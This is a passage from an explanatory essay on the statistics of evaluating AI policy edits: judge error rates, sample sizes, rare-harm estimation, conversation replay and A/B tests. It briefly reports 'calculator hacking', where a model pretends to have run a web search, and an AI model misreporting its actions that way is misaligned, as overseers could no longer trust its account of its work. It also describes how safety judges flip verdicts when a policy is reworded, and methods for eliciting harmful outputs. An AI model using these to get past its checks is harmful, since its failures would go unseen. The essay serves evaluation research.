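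If a judge has 90 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity, J is 0.8. The true warning rates of 80 and 78 percent become measured rates of 74.0 and 72.4 percent, so the measured drop is 1.6 points instead of two. If sensitivity and specificity are both 80 percent, J is 0.6 and the measured drop is 1.2 points.

The smaller drop is harder to detect, and the judge's mistakes also add noise. If those mistakes are independent from one answer to the next, the variance of the paired difference rises from 0.16 to 0.28 with the 90 percent judge and to 0.38 with the 80 percent judge. The sample-size formula then gives these numbers:

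| Sensitivity and specificity | Visible part of a 2-point drop | Scenarios needed, all that call for a warning | Scenarios needed, only ambiguous mentions of a risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 2.0 points | about 3,100 | 79 |
| 90 percent | 1.6 points | about 8,700 | 134 |
| 80 percent | 1.2 points | about 20,600 | 253 |

The last column covers the 20-point drop in ambiguous scenarios, on the cautious assumption that those scenarios are all alike. Even with the worst judge in the table, the targeted test remains small.

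It is pessimistic to assume that a judge's mistakes are independent. On some scenarios a judge may give every answer the same verdict, and those mistakes cancel when the reviewers subtract one version's score from the other's. If all the mistakes were of this kind, the reviewers would need about 3,900 scenarios with the 90 percent judge and 5,200 with the 80 percent judge. Real judges probably fall between these extremes.

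Overall accuracy is a poor guide to J. A judge that marked every answer as containing a warning would classify 80 percent of the old version's answers correctly, but its J would be zero and it would never detect a change. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 responses, of which 8.3 percent violated a safety policy. Judge A caught 76 percent of the violations and cleared 85 percent of the acceptable responses, while Judge B caught 57 percent and cleared 92 percent. B was more accurate overall (90 percent against 85), but A had the higher J (0.61 against 0.49).

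Collot and colleagues therefore recommend choosing judges by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which ranks judges in the same order as J. This is better than choosing by accuracy, but it doesn't account for noise. Judge A's more frequent false alarms increase the variance. If the reviewers compared two separate samples with about this rate of violations, they would need only about 2 percent fewer responses with A than with B.

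### More scenarios or more raters

If raters' mistakes are independent, reviewers can reduce their effect by having several raters score each answer. Those raters could instead score answers to new scenarios, so reviewers have to choose how to divide the raters' work.

Homan and colleagues studied this choice by simulation, because hardly any real dataset has enough ratings per item. They fitted statistical distributions to existing ratings, including a Stanford collection in which five people rated the toxicity of each of 107,620 comments, and then generated as many artificial ratings as they needed. One simulated model drew its scores from the same distribution as the human raters, and another drew from a slightly distorted version. They asked how much data a test needed to show that the first model was better.

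Five to ten ratings per item were often too few. When Homan and colleagues measured performance by mean absolute error, a test with 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters per item to reach significance. They also found that, for a fixed total number of ratings, it could be better to use fewer items with as many as 100 ratings each. The simulated models gave as many responses per item as the humans did, so some of this benefit came from sampling the models more often.

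The best split between more items and more ratings per item depends on the metric. Mean absolute error is the average distance between a model's score for an item and the average human rating. With only a few raters, the human average is unreliable, and even a perfect model's scores will differ from it. Distances can't be negative, so these errors don't cancel across items, and adding items won't remove them. But Homan and colleagues found that extra items helped more than extra ratings when the metric counts the items on which one model comes closer to the human average than the other. Small errors in the averages seldom change which model is closer.

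The warning rate is a simple average of ones and zeros, so independent rating errors do cancel across scenarios. If scenarios cost nothing, the reviewers should use one rater per answer and as many scenarios as possible, because each new scenario reduces every source of noise, while another rater reduces only rating noise. But scenarios take work to write. Let S be the variance that rating mistakes add when one person scores each answer, and let V be the variance from everything else. If a new scenario costs C, and having one more person score both versions' answers costs c, the cheapest test uses this many raters per answer:

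R = √[(S × C) / (V × c)]

For raters who are right 90 percent of the time, S is 0.18 and V is about 0.10. If writing a scenario costs ten times as much as scoring its two answers once, R is about four. Averaging four people's scores reduces the number of scenarios needed from about 8,700 to 4,500 but roughly doubles the total number of ratings. If writing a scenario costs no more than scoring its answers once, one rater per answer is enough.

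This calculation ignores the habits that people bring to everything they rate. If five strict raters score the same 20 comments, they will rate all 20 more harshly than other people would. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) accounted for these habits by resampling real raters along with their ratings. They compared the results with simulations that drew each item's ratings separately. For the Stanford toxicity data, where the same group of people rated all 20 comments in a batch, the table gives the smallest total number of ratings that reached significance and the best number of ratings per comment at that total.

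| Metric | Ignoring raters' habits | Including raters' habits |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the majority label | 500 ratings, 1 per comment | 2,500 ratings, 1 per comment |
| Items won | 500 ratings, 4 per comment | 2,500 ratings, 4 per comment |
| Mean absolute error | 500 ratings, 9 per comment | 1,000 ratings, 20 per comment |

On a second dataset, in which 123 people each rated the safety of the same 350 conversations, the best number of raters for mean absolute error rose from 40 to 100, the most that Pandita and colleagues tried. These results are for a large difference between models, because the simulation randomized 30 percent of the worse model's responses. When it randomized 20 percent, even 50,000 ratings of the safety conversations weren't enough to detect a difference in accuracy.

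Reviewers of a policy edit can avoid much of this problem by having the same person score both versions' answers to a scenario without knowing which version produced which. A strict rater will be strict with both, so most of the strictness will cancel in the difference between the scores. The 25-rater figure doesn't apply directly to the warning test, because it is for mean absolute error. Reviewers should still record who gave each rating, so that they can measure raters' habits instead of assuming there are none.

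### Why judges still need human labels

A judge can score 20,600 scenarios in less time than a person needs for a few hundred, so the numbers in the earlier table may not seem to matter. The difficulty is that nobody knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity without checking its verdicts against human labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both from a calibration set, a sample of answers that people have labeled, and then correcting the measured rate:

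corrected rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen introduced this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Dividing by J restores the effect to its proper size but enlarges the chance error by the same factor, so the statistical test gains no power. Uncertainty about sensitivity and specificity adds error.

The correction can also mislead if reviewers apply one pair of error rates to both versions when the judge scores one version's answers less accurately. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an extreme case. On a set of biology questions, the model Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge, Mistral Large, rated it 12.7 points less accurate. The judge's J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. Correcting both models'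 scores with shared error rates increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind. A method that used separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

Fiedler's mathematics questions are a closer parallel to a small policy edit, because the two models were almost equally accurate. Gemma led by 0.3 points, but it trailed by 4.6 points in the same judge's raw scores, with a confidence interval that excluded zero, even though the estimated difference in J between the models was not statistically significant.

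Two versions of the same model should be easier to score consistently than Gemma and Qwen. But the warning edit has such a small effect that even a slight inconsistency matters. If the new wording makes the model's warnings gentler and the judge's sensitivity falls from 90 to 88 percent as a result, the measured drop doubles from 1.6 to 3.2 points. If the new warnings are instead easier to recognize and sensitivity rises to 92 percent, the measured drop disappears. To detect a two-point change in sensitivity with 80 percent power, people would have to label about 3,800 warnings from each version, which is more work than scoring the whole 3,100-scenario test by hand.

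The reviewers don't have to assume that the judge is consistent if people label a random sample of both versions' answers. They estimate the judge's bias from the average gap between its scores and the human labels, then subtract it from the judge's average on a much larger set. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how many human labels such methods can save. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels, each human label is worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) labels in a test without a judge, however many answers the judge scores.

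Dorner and colleagues proved that a judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed when its rate of agreement with those labels is at least 50 percent but no higher than the evaluated model's own score. The proof assumes yes-or-no scores, random sampling and a method that gives unbiased estimates. Larger savings are possible when judging is much easier than the task or the judge is much stronger than the model. In their main experiments, savings exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

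For the warning rate, the model's score is 80 percent. A judge with 80 percent sensitivity and specificity meets the condition, and the formula gives a factor of 1.36, which reduces the number of human labels needed by about a quarter. With 90 percent sensitivity and specificity, the judge agrees with people more often than the model gives warnings, so the limit of two doesn't apply, but the factor is still only 2.1.

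These results are for one model's score, and the savings on a paired difference can be smaller or larger. If the 90 percent judge makes independent mistakes, people still have to label both answers to about 2,000 of the original 3,100 scenarios, no matter how many more the judge scores. If all its mistakes come from blind spots that affect both versions equally, people need to label only about 600 scenarios. Recognizing a warning is easier than knowing when to give one, so a good judge might do better than 90 percent. A judge with 98 percent sensitivity and specificity would reduce the number to about 660 even if its mistakes were independent.

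### When the edit changes the judge

Unlike ordinary model comparisons, policy edits usually change how compliance is measured, because the judge reads the policy. In Model Spec Evals, for example, GPT-5 Thinking grades each response against the Spec five times, and OpenAI uses the median. This reduces random variation between verdicts, but all five are based on the same text. Guo and Wolfe acknowledge that newer models would score somewhat higher in any case, because OpenAI had changed the Spec since it trained the older ones.

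Rewording a policy can change a judge's verdicts even when the meaning stays the same. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had judges decide whether AI agents had acted safely under a written policy. Each judge saw the same records of agent behavior with different wordings of the policy. One rewrite rearranged the syntax, another replaced words with equivalents ("is prohibited from" for "must not"), and a third moved the exceptions into a section at the front. Three people compared the rewrites with the original, and all had to agree that the policy's force, scope, exceptions, burden of proof, default rule and threshold for risk had not changed.

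Judges sometimes change their verdicts even when the prompt stays the same. Weng and colleagues measured how often this happens by running identical prompts three times at a temperature of zero, then subtracted this baseline from the verdict changes that followed a rewrite. They tested GPT-5.4 mini on 500 records and the other judges on 200 to 245. In a separate test on 200 records, they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which ought to change verdicts.

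| Judge | Flips with identical prompts | Extra flips, all equivalent rewrites | Extra flips, exceptions moved | Flips from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

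Weng and colleagues emphasize that DeepSeek changed 9.1 percent of its verdicts when only the position of the exceptions changed. They report one higher figure, 10.4 percent for Gemini after the syntax rewrite, but Gemini often returned verdicts in a format their software couldn't read. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only frontier-scale judge, showed no extra flips. A strong judge may therefore solve this part of the problem, although one model on 200 records is limited evidence. Among the four cheaper judges, GPT-5.4 mini had the lowest rate of extra flips under this policy but the highest under a second policy, so reviewers should test their judge on the policy they use.

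Flipped verdicts change the average only when more flip in one direction than the other. If 9.1 percent of verdicts flip, half in each direction, the compliance rate stays the same but the comparison becomes noisier. If 60 percent of the flips go one way and 40 percent the other, the rate moves by 1.8 points, which is more than the warning edit's visible effect with a 90 percent judge.

Verdict flips caused by changes in meaning are much less likely to cancel out. When the policy became more lenient, all but one of the 516 flips across the five judges went from unsafe to safe. Smaller changes can also shift verdicts in a consistent direction. Listing the conditions for a safe verdict before those for an unsafe one made three of the judges more likely to answer "safe". Adding irrelevant details such as version numbers and review notes flipped 2.5 to 10.5 percent of verdicts, mostly toward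 "unsafe". A developer who updates a policy's date and version number along with one clause could therefore change the model's compliance score without changing the model.

### Scoring both models under both texts

The reviewers can separate a change in the model from a change in the judge by scoring both versions' answers under both policy texts. This two-by-two design requires twice as many verdicts but no extra answers from either model.

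In the warning example, the edit changed "has not mentioned" to "seems unaware of". Suppose an otherwise perfect judge scores compliance with this clause. Under the old text, compliance equals the warning rate. Under the new text, in half of the ambiguous scenarios, the judge classifies the user as already aware of the danger and scores any answer as compliant, with or without a warning.

Ambiguous scenarios are a tenth of the test. The old model warns in 80 percent of them, so its compliance there rises to 90 percent under the new text. The new model warns in 60 percent, and its compliance there rises to 80. Both models still score 80 percent on the other scenarios. Over the whole test, the results are:

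| | Scored under the old text | Scored under the new text |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80 percent | 81 percent |
| New model | 78 percent | 80 percent |

If reviewers score each model under the policy in force at the time, both models will score 80 percent and the reviewers will see no change. The new model gives warnings two percentage points less often, but the new policy permits the omissions it caused. Running more scenarios would only make the reviewers more confident that nothing had changed.

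The judge's instructions are the same within each column. Scores drop by the full two points with the old text and by one point with the new text. The answers are the same within each row, so the differences across a row come from the text. They are one point for the old model and two for the new.

Comparisons across a row are much more precise than comparisons down a column, because in a row the judge scores the same answers twice and only changed verdicts add noise. With 3,100 scenarios, the standard error of the new model's two-point rise is about a quarter of a point if the judge is consistent. The same test would detect the one-point drop in the right-hand column only about 30 percent of the time.

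To find out how much of a row's change comes from the new meaning rather than the wording, the reviewers can add a third text that paraphrases the old clause. If scores move as much under the paraphrase as under the new clause, the judge is reacting to the wording. The reviewers should also run some prompts twice unchanged, as Weng and colleagues did, to measure the judge's ordinary inconsistency.

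The new text is the right standard for deciding whether training succeeded, because it describes what the company now wants. The old text is better for detecting harm, because a judge using it still counts every missing warning. For this edit, the reviewers could also give the judge a rubric that mentions neither policy and covers only whether the answer tells the user about the danger of low blood sugar. That rubric stays the same when the clause changes, and it measures the warning rate directly. Such a rubric would be harder to write for a clause about tone or good judgment, where scorers have little besides the policy itself to guide them.

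## Detecting changes in rare harms

Most missing warnings do no harm, because the user already knows about the danger or never carries out the plan. The reviewers worry more about the rarer case where someone in real danger gets a plan without a warning. Suppose that in one conversation in 2,000, a user mentions in passing a medical condition that makes their plan dangerous, like the person who wants to fast while taking insulin. Under the old wording, the model fails to warn 20 percent of these users, so one conversation in 10,000 contains a harmful response. Under the new wording, it fails to warn 40 percent, and the rate rises to two in 10,000.

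The edit doubled the number of people at risk but changed only one response in 10,000. A random sample of ordinary size will contain very few harmful responses from either version, so the difference between the two counts will be mostly due to chance.

### When a test finds no harm

Suppose the reviewers run the new version on 3,100 ordinary conversations and find no harmful response. If the true rate of harmful responses is p, the probability that n independent conversations contain none is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. That probability falls to 5 percent when np is about 3.0, the natural logarithm of 20. A rate above 3/n would produce at least one harmful response more than 95 percent of the time. After n trials with no events, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

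For 3,100 conversations, the limit is about one in 1,000, nearly ten times the old version's true rate. The clean result is also unsurprising, because a test of this size would show no harm from the new version 54 percent of the time. The reviewers would need 30,000 clean conversations to lower the limit to one in 10,000.

The rule assumes that the conversations represent real use and that the scorer catches every harmful response. If it catches only 80 percent of them, the limit rises to 3.75/n. Even a very low limit on the new version's rate wouldn't show whether the edit had raised that rate.

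### Comparing two rare rates

To compare versions, the reviewers can adapt the earlier sample-size formula. When an event is rare, its variance is almost the same as its rate, p. If each version answers a separate sample of n conversations, a test at the conventional settings needs:

n ≈ 7.85 × (p_A + p_B) / (p_B − p_A)²

| Old rate | New rate | Conversations per version | Expected harmful responses, old and new |
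|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | about 235,000 | 24 and 47 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 in 10,000 | about 785,000 | 79 and 118 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 in 10,000 | about 16.5 million | 1,650 and 1,810 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 | about 2.4 million | 24 and 47 |

The last column shows why studying rare harms takes so many conversations. Detecting a doubling takes about 70 harmful responses in total, however rare they are, and the reviewers have to run enough conversations to find them. Pairing reduces the number of conversations needed by less than it did for the warning rate, because the two versions seldom fail in the same conversation. In the invented case, the number falls from 235,000 to about 173,000.

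A 10 percent rise in a rare harm can affect many people. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025). If one in 10,000 of them received a harmful response each week, 80,000 people would be affected, and a 10 percent rise would add 8,000 more every week. To detect that rise, the developer would have to score about 33 million conversations across the two versions.

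Scoring errors also increase the required sample size more when the harm is rare. Suppose a judge catches 90 percent of harmful responses and wrongly flags only one harmless response in 1,000. In 10,000 of the old version's conversations, it will flag about ten harmless responses and probably the single harmful one. With that many false alarms, detecting the doubling takes about 2.2 million conversations per version instead of 235,000. If people check every flagged response without error, the number falls to about 260,000, and they read only about 600 responses.

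### Published base rates

Few developers publish how often dangerous situations come up. OpenAI did so on the day of its October 2025 Model Spec revision. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives initial estimates for three kinds of distress:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07 percent | 0.01 percent |
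| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15 percent | 0.05 percent |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15 percent | 0.03 percent |

In the suicide row, the figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. With 800 million users, the figures in the middle column correspond, from top to bottom, to about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people a week.

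These figures show how many users may be in distress, not how many receive a bad response. For ordinary traffic, OpenAI gave only relative improvements, estimating that its latest GPT-5 update had reduced inadequate responses by 65 to 80 percent. It published failure rates for deliberately difficult conversations, such as 9 percent on suicide and self-harm, but these conversations, like those in its other safety tests, don't represent ordinary traffic.

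Suppose a model responds badly to 5 percent of the messages that show signs of psychosis or mania, and these bad responses make up one in 200,000 of its responses overall. If an edit raised the share from 5 to 6 percent, the reviewers would need about 86 million randomly chosen messages per version to detect the change. If they could collect just the messages that show these signs, they would need about 8,200 per version.

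People would still have to decide which responses were bad. OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 responses in serious mental health situations, and pairs of experts agreed on whether a response was desirable 71 to 77 percent of the time. Under the same assumptions used for the automated judges of Model Spec compliance, each expert would be right 82 to 87 percent of the time. Having experts review flagged responses would therefore still leave some scoring errors, although it is much better than relying on the flags alone.

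OpenAI also cautions that small differences in how it measures such rare conversations can greatly change the reported numbers, and that later figures may not be comparable to earlier ones. If a published rate moves from 0.07 to 0.08 percent, a new classifier or a change in who uses the product may be the cause.

### Oversampling risky conversations

Reviewers can use the gap between 86 million messages and 8,200 to reduce the work. They can divide traffic into groups by risk, take a large sample from the riskiest group and smaller samples from the others, and measure the failure rate in each. They then multiply each group's rate by its share of real traffic and add the results. This reweighting corrects for the oversampling of the riskiest group.

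In the warning example, the risky group is one conversation in 2,000, and a targeted test can detect the rise in failures from 20 to 40 percent with about 79 conversations. To convert that into a rate for all traffic, the reviewers need to know how common the group is. Estimating its share to within 20 percent takes about 96 examples ((1.96 / 0.2)²), so they would have to classify about 192,000 real conversations. Classifying these takes much less work than testing them, because neither version has to answer them. If the reviewers care only about the relative change, they can skip this step, because the group's share is the same for both versions.

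This method can miss harm in the other 99.95 percent of traffic. If the reviewers test 10,000 conversations from it and find no harm, the rule of three implies that the rate there could still be three in 10,000, which is more than all the harm in the risky group under either wording. The method therefore works only if the reviewers have good reason to think the risky group contains nearly all the dangerous conversations. A classifier that looks for the names of drugs, for example, would miss a user who writes about "my shots".

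### Measuring output probabilities

Other harms are rare because the model almost always refuses the dangerous request, even though the request itself may be common. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small models 313 harmful requests without trying to get around their safeguards. When Llama 3.1 8B gave its most predictable answer to each request, 1.6 percent of the requests produced a harmful answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74 percent produced at least one. Qwen 2.5 7B had the same 1.6 percent rate with one answer per request but only 64 percent with 10,000, so testing one answer per request would not have shown which model was safer.

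Ten thousand answers per request is too many for routine testing, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, an older statistical method for rare events. They made an unsafe copy of each model by adding a vector to its internal activations that pushed it toward harmful answers. They then sampled k answers from the unsafe copy and corrected for the push:

estimated probability = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x) / q(x)

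Here h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 if it isn't, p(x) is the probability that the original model gives x, and q(x) is the probability that the unsafe copy gives x. If the copy is 100 times as likely as the original to give a harmful answer, that answer counts as one hundredth of an event.

With this correction, the estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. An ordinary sample of that size would contain no harmful answers about 95 percent of the time.

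The estimate is unbiased only if the unsafe copy can produce every answer that the original can. To guarantee this, Angell and colleagues blended the two models or switched back to the original partway through an answer. The method also requires access to the model's internals and exact output probabilities, which most people outside the developer don't have. Brute-force sampling of 10,000 answers can't confirm probabilities much below one in 10,000, so there is less evidence that the method is accurate for rarer outputs.

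*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses rarer outputs, with probabilities from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Its method breaks the path to a rare event into stages and multiplies together the probabilities of reaching each stage from the one before. For example, nine stages with a probability of one in ten each give an overall probability of one in a billion, but each stage is common enough to sample. One of the paper's demonstrations uses a single-layer language model, which is far simpler than a commercial chatbot.

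These methods wouldn't help much with the warning edit. The harm is rare because few users are in danger, and the model already fails to warn 20 to 40 percent of those who are. Even if the reviewers knew both versions' exact failure probabilities in every conversation, they would still need about 15,700 randomly chosen conversations, of which about eight would involve a user in danger. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so knowing the exact probability for one request doesn't help much in estimating it for another.

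### Extrapolating from the worst scenarios

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict what would happen in conversations that testers never run. For each test prompt, they measured the elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behavior. They then looked at how fast the highest probabilities grew as they added prompts, and extended the trend.

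Jones and colleagues converted each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and plotted the scores of the ten riskiest prompts against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. The trend on this plot is roughly a straight line, as extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maximums, predicts for a wide range of distributions.

For example, suppose a test with 1,000 prompts shows that the riskiest 1 percent have elicitation probabilities of at least 0.1 percent, and the riskiest 0.1 percent have probabilities of at least 1 percent. Between these two thresholds, the natural logarithm of the probability shrinks in magnitude by a third, from −6.9 to −4.6. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in rarity, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 will have a probability of about 4.6 percent, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 13 percent.

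Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on Claude models, using up to 100,000 generated requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. When they used samples of 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, which measured probabilities by repeatedly sampling answers, the average error was about a factor of 1.5.

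A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten is useful for deciding whether a danger deserves attention, but not for detecting a doubling in its rate. Forecasts for two versions would share some error if they used the same prompts, but Jones and colleagues didn't test that. In their closest experiment, they used forecasts to predict which of two models would find the more effective attack with a fixed budget. The forecasts were right 63 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for always choosing the model that won more often. Their accuracy rose to 79 percent when the true probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100.

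The method also assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, but Jones and colleagues point out that attackers adapt to a model and users find new uses for it. The longest forecasts they checked covered about 1,000 times as many prompts as the test, and a service with billions of conversations would require extrapolating much further.

Another approach is to search directly for prompts that make a model fail. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) explains that such a search can show how a model fails without showing how likely real users are to cause that failure. Its method, RARETRAP, draws prompts from a known probability distribution so that it can assign a probability to the failures it finds. The reviewers would still have to show that this distribution resembles the prompts their users send. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE)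 on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) studies models that have been trained further, which is closer to the reviewers' situation.

### Replaying real conversations

To avoid guessing what users will ask, OpenAI replays past conversations through a new model, as it did in its broad test of GPT-5.5. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) checked how well this method forecasts 20 kinds of misbehavior. They ran the same automated graders on each new model's responses to random past ChatGPT conversations and, after release, on real traffic. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

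The forecasts of misbehavior rates in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) were accurate enough to be useful. The reported median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000. When the true rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between releases, replay predicted the direction correctly 84 percent of the time.

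Replay did worse on small changes, which matter most for policy edits. Williams and colleagues compared replay's forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the assumption that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Replay was more accurate for eight of the 11 misbehaviors whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but for only three of the nine that changed less. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2.

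Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay system and the live product, such as tools that behaved differently. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of the live system, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Reviewers of a small edit can avoid part of this problem by replaying the same conversations with both the old and new versions and comparing the results with each other instead of with live traffic. Errors in the replay system should then affect both versions similarly, though they may not cancel completely.

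Reviewers should not judge a policy change by comparing last month's live rate with this month's, because the rate can change for other reasons. Williams and colleagues found that misbehavior rates typically varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI kept updating system prompts.

Replay also has limited power to detect changes in rare behaviors. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than one message in 200,000. For detecting entirely new kinds of misbehavior, Williams and colleagues set a threshold of about 0.003 percent, which is also the rule-of-three upper limit when 100,000 conversations contain no cases. Even if both versions answered all 1.3 million conversations, a rate of one in 10,000 would have to rise by about 38 percent for an unpaired test to detect the change reliably. A rate of one in 200,000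 would have to more than triple.

Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions of their study could oversample risky conversations and reweight the results. That would help with known dangers, but not with failures that depend on a new feature or a new way of using the model, because old conversations don't contain them. The study also left out some traffic, including business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. It tested only one response per conversation, so it could miss harms that build up over many turns. Developers may learn about such harms only from real users, which is one reason to release a new version to a few people first.

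### The same problem in driving

Makers of driverless cars faced this problem earlier. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a driverless fleet would, by the rule of three, have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

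No real fleet will be perfect, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distance needed to compare rates:

| Goal | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| Estimate a death rate equal to the human one to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion |
| Show that a death rate 20 percent below the human one is lower, with 80 percent power | 11 billion |
| Show that a death rate 5 percent below the human one is lower, with 80 percent power | 215 billion |

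The last two figures are calculated as if the human rate were known exactly. Kalra and Paddock note that it isn't, and that comparing two uncertain rates would need more miles. A comparison of two versions of the driving software would involve two uncertain rates. At the same settings, the two-group formula gives about 25.5 billion miles for each version to detect a 20 percent difference.

Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is close to the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, but only about a fortieth of the 11 billion. At the 2013 national fatality rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance, which is far too few for a precise comparison.

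Waymo has much stronger evidence about injuries because they are more common and the difference from human drivers is large. Its cars had about 183 crashes that caused an injury, while the company estimates that human drivers would have had about 1,024 over the same distance on similar streets. For crashes that caused serious injury or death, the figures are about three and 58. Waymo explains that a comparison reaches significance sooner when there are more events or when the rates are further apart. With a small edit to a behavior policy, there are usually few events to count and only a small difference between the rates.

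Even crashes are hard to count consistently. For *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, IIHS, an insurer-funded American road safety institute, studied crash reports from several driverless fleets. Its researchers had to remove about a quarter of the reported crashes, including some in which the automation was off or no real crash had occurred. They then had to judge which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

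In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to an engineering mailing list, a researcher objects that the RAND calculation ignores everything known about a car before it is driven. The researcher argues that nobody would build such a car without extensive precautions, so the useful question is how much confidence safe driving adds to what those precautions already justify. Even then, strong claims are hard to prove because the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence. Reviewers of the warning edit also have prior evidence, such as how the model responded to similar edits in the past. But if they are already nearly certain that three words can't do any harm, a small test that finds no harm will leave them just as certain, whether or not they are right.

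Waymo approves new software without waiting for crash statistics. It judges each release with a separate set of safety methods and later uses its record on the road to check whether those methods work.

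## Tests on live users, and two harmful updates that passed review

Replayed conversations don't show how people react to a new version, so developers also try it on some of their users. In a randomized test, or A/B test, software assigns each user by chance to a treatment group, which gets the new version, or a control group, which keeps the old one. With enough users, the groups will be nearly alike in everything that could affect the results, including things nobody thought to record. News events and school holidays affect both groups equally. If the results differ by more than chance can explain, the new version is almost certainly the cause.

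The ratings, preferences and usage patterns that OpenAI compares in its A/B tests measure how users react to the model, not whether it follows its policy. The ratings also come from users who choose to give them, and those users may not be typical. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, finds it obvious why a frustrated user clicks thumbs-down, but has "long wondered" who regularly clicks thumbs-up.

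### How many ratings a test needs

Suppose that 2 percent of rated responses get a thumbs-down, and the reviewers want to detect a relative change of 1 percent, from 2.00 to 2.02 percent. The two groups contain different people with different conversations, so the reviewers can't use a paired comparison. They can use the formula for comparing two rare rates, but with the exact variance of each rate, p(1 − p), instead of p. The two variances add up to about 0.039. If the ratings are independent, each group therefore needs 7.85 × 0.039 / 0.0002², or about 7.7 million rated responses. Larger changes need far fewer:

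| New thumbs-down rate | Relative change | Rated responses per group |
|---|---|---|
| 2.02 percent | 1 percent | about 7.7 million |
| 2.1 percent | 5 percent | about 315,000 |
| 2.2 percent | 10 percent | about 81,000 |
| 4 percent | 100 percent | about 1,100 |

Most responses get no rating, so the test needs many more conversations than this. Suppose a chatbot has 800 million weekly users, who each receive 20 responses a week and rate one in 100 of them. Each group, if it contains 1 percent of users, will produce 1.6 million ratings a week, so detecting the 1 percent change will take nearly five weeks.

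One person's ratings also tend to be alike. If each rater gives five ratings, with a correlation of 0.2 between them, the required number of ratings rises from 7.7 million to about 13.9 million. Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019) studied this problem at Uber in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*. They randomly divided users who had received the same version into two groups, and found that treating a person's repeated sessions as independent produced too many false alarms. They corrected the standard error by splitting each group's users into ten parts, leaving out one part at a time, and measuring how much the average changed.

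### When the metric misses the behavior

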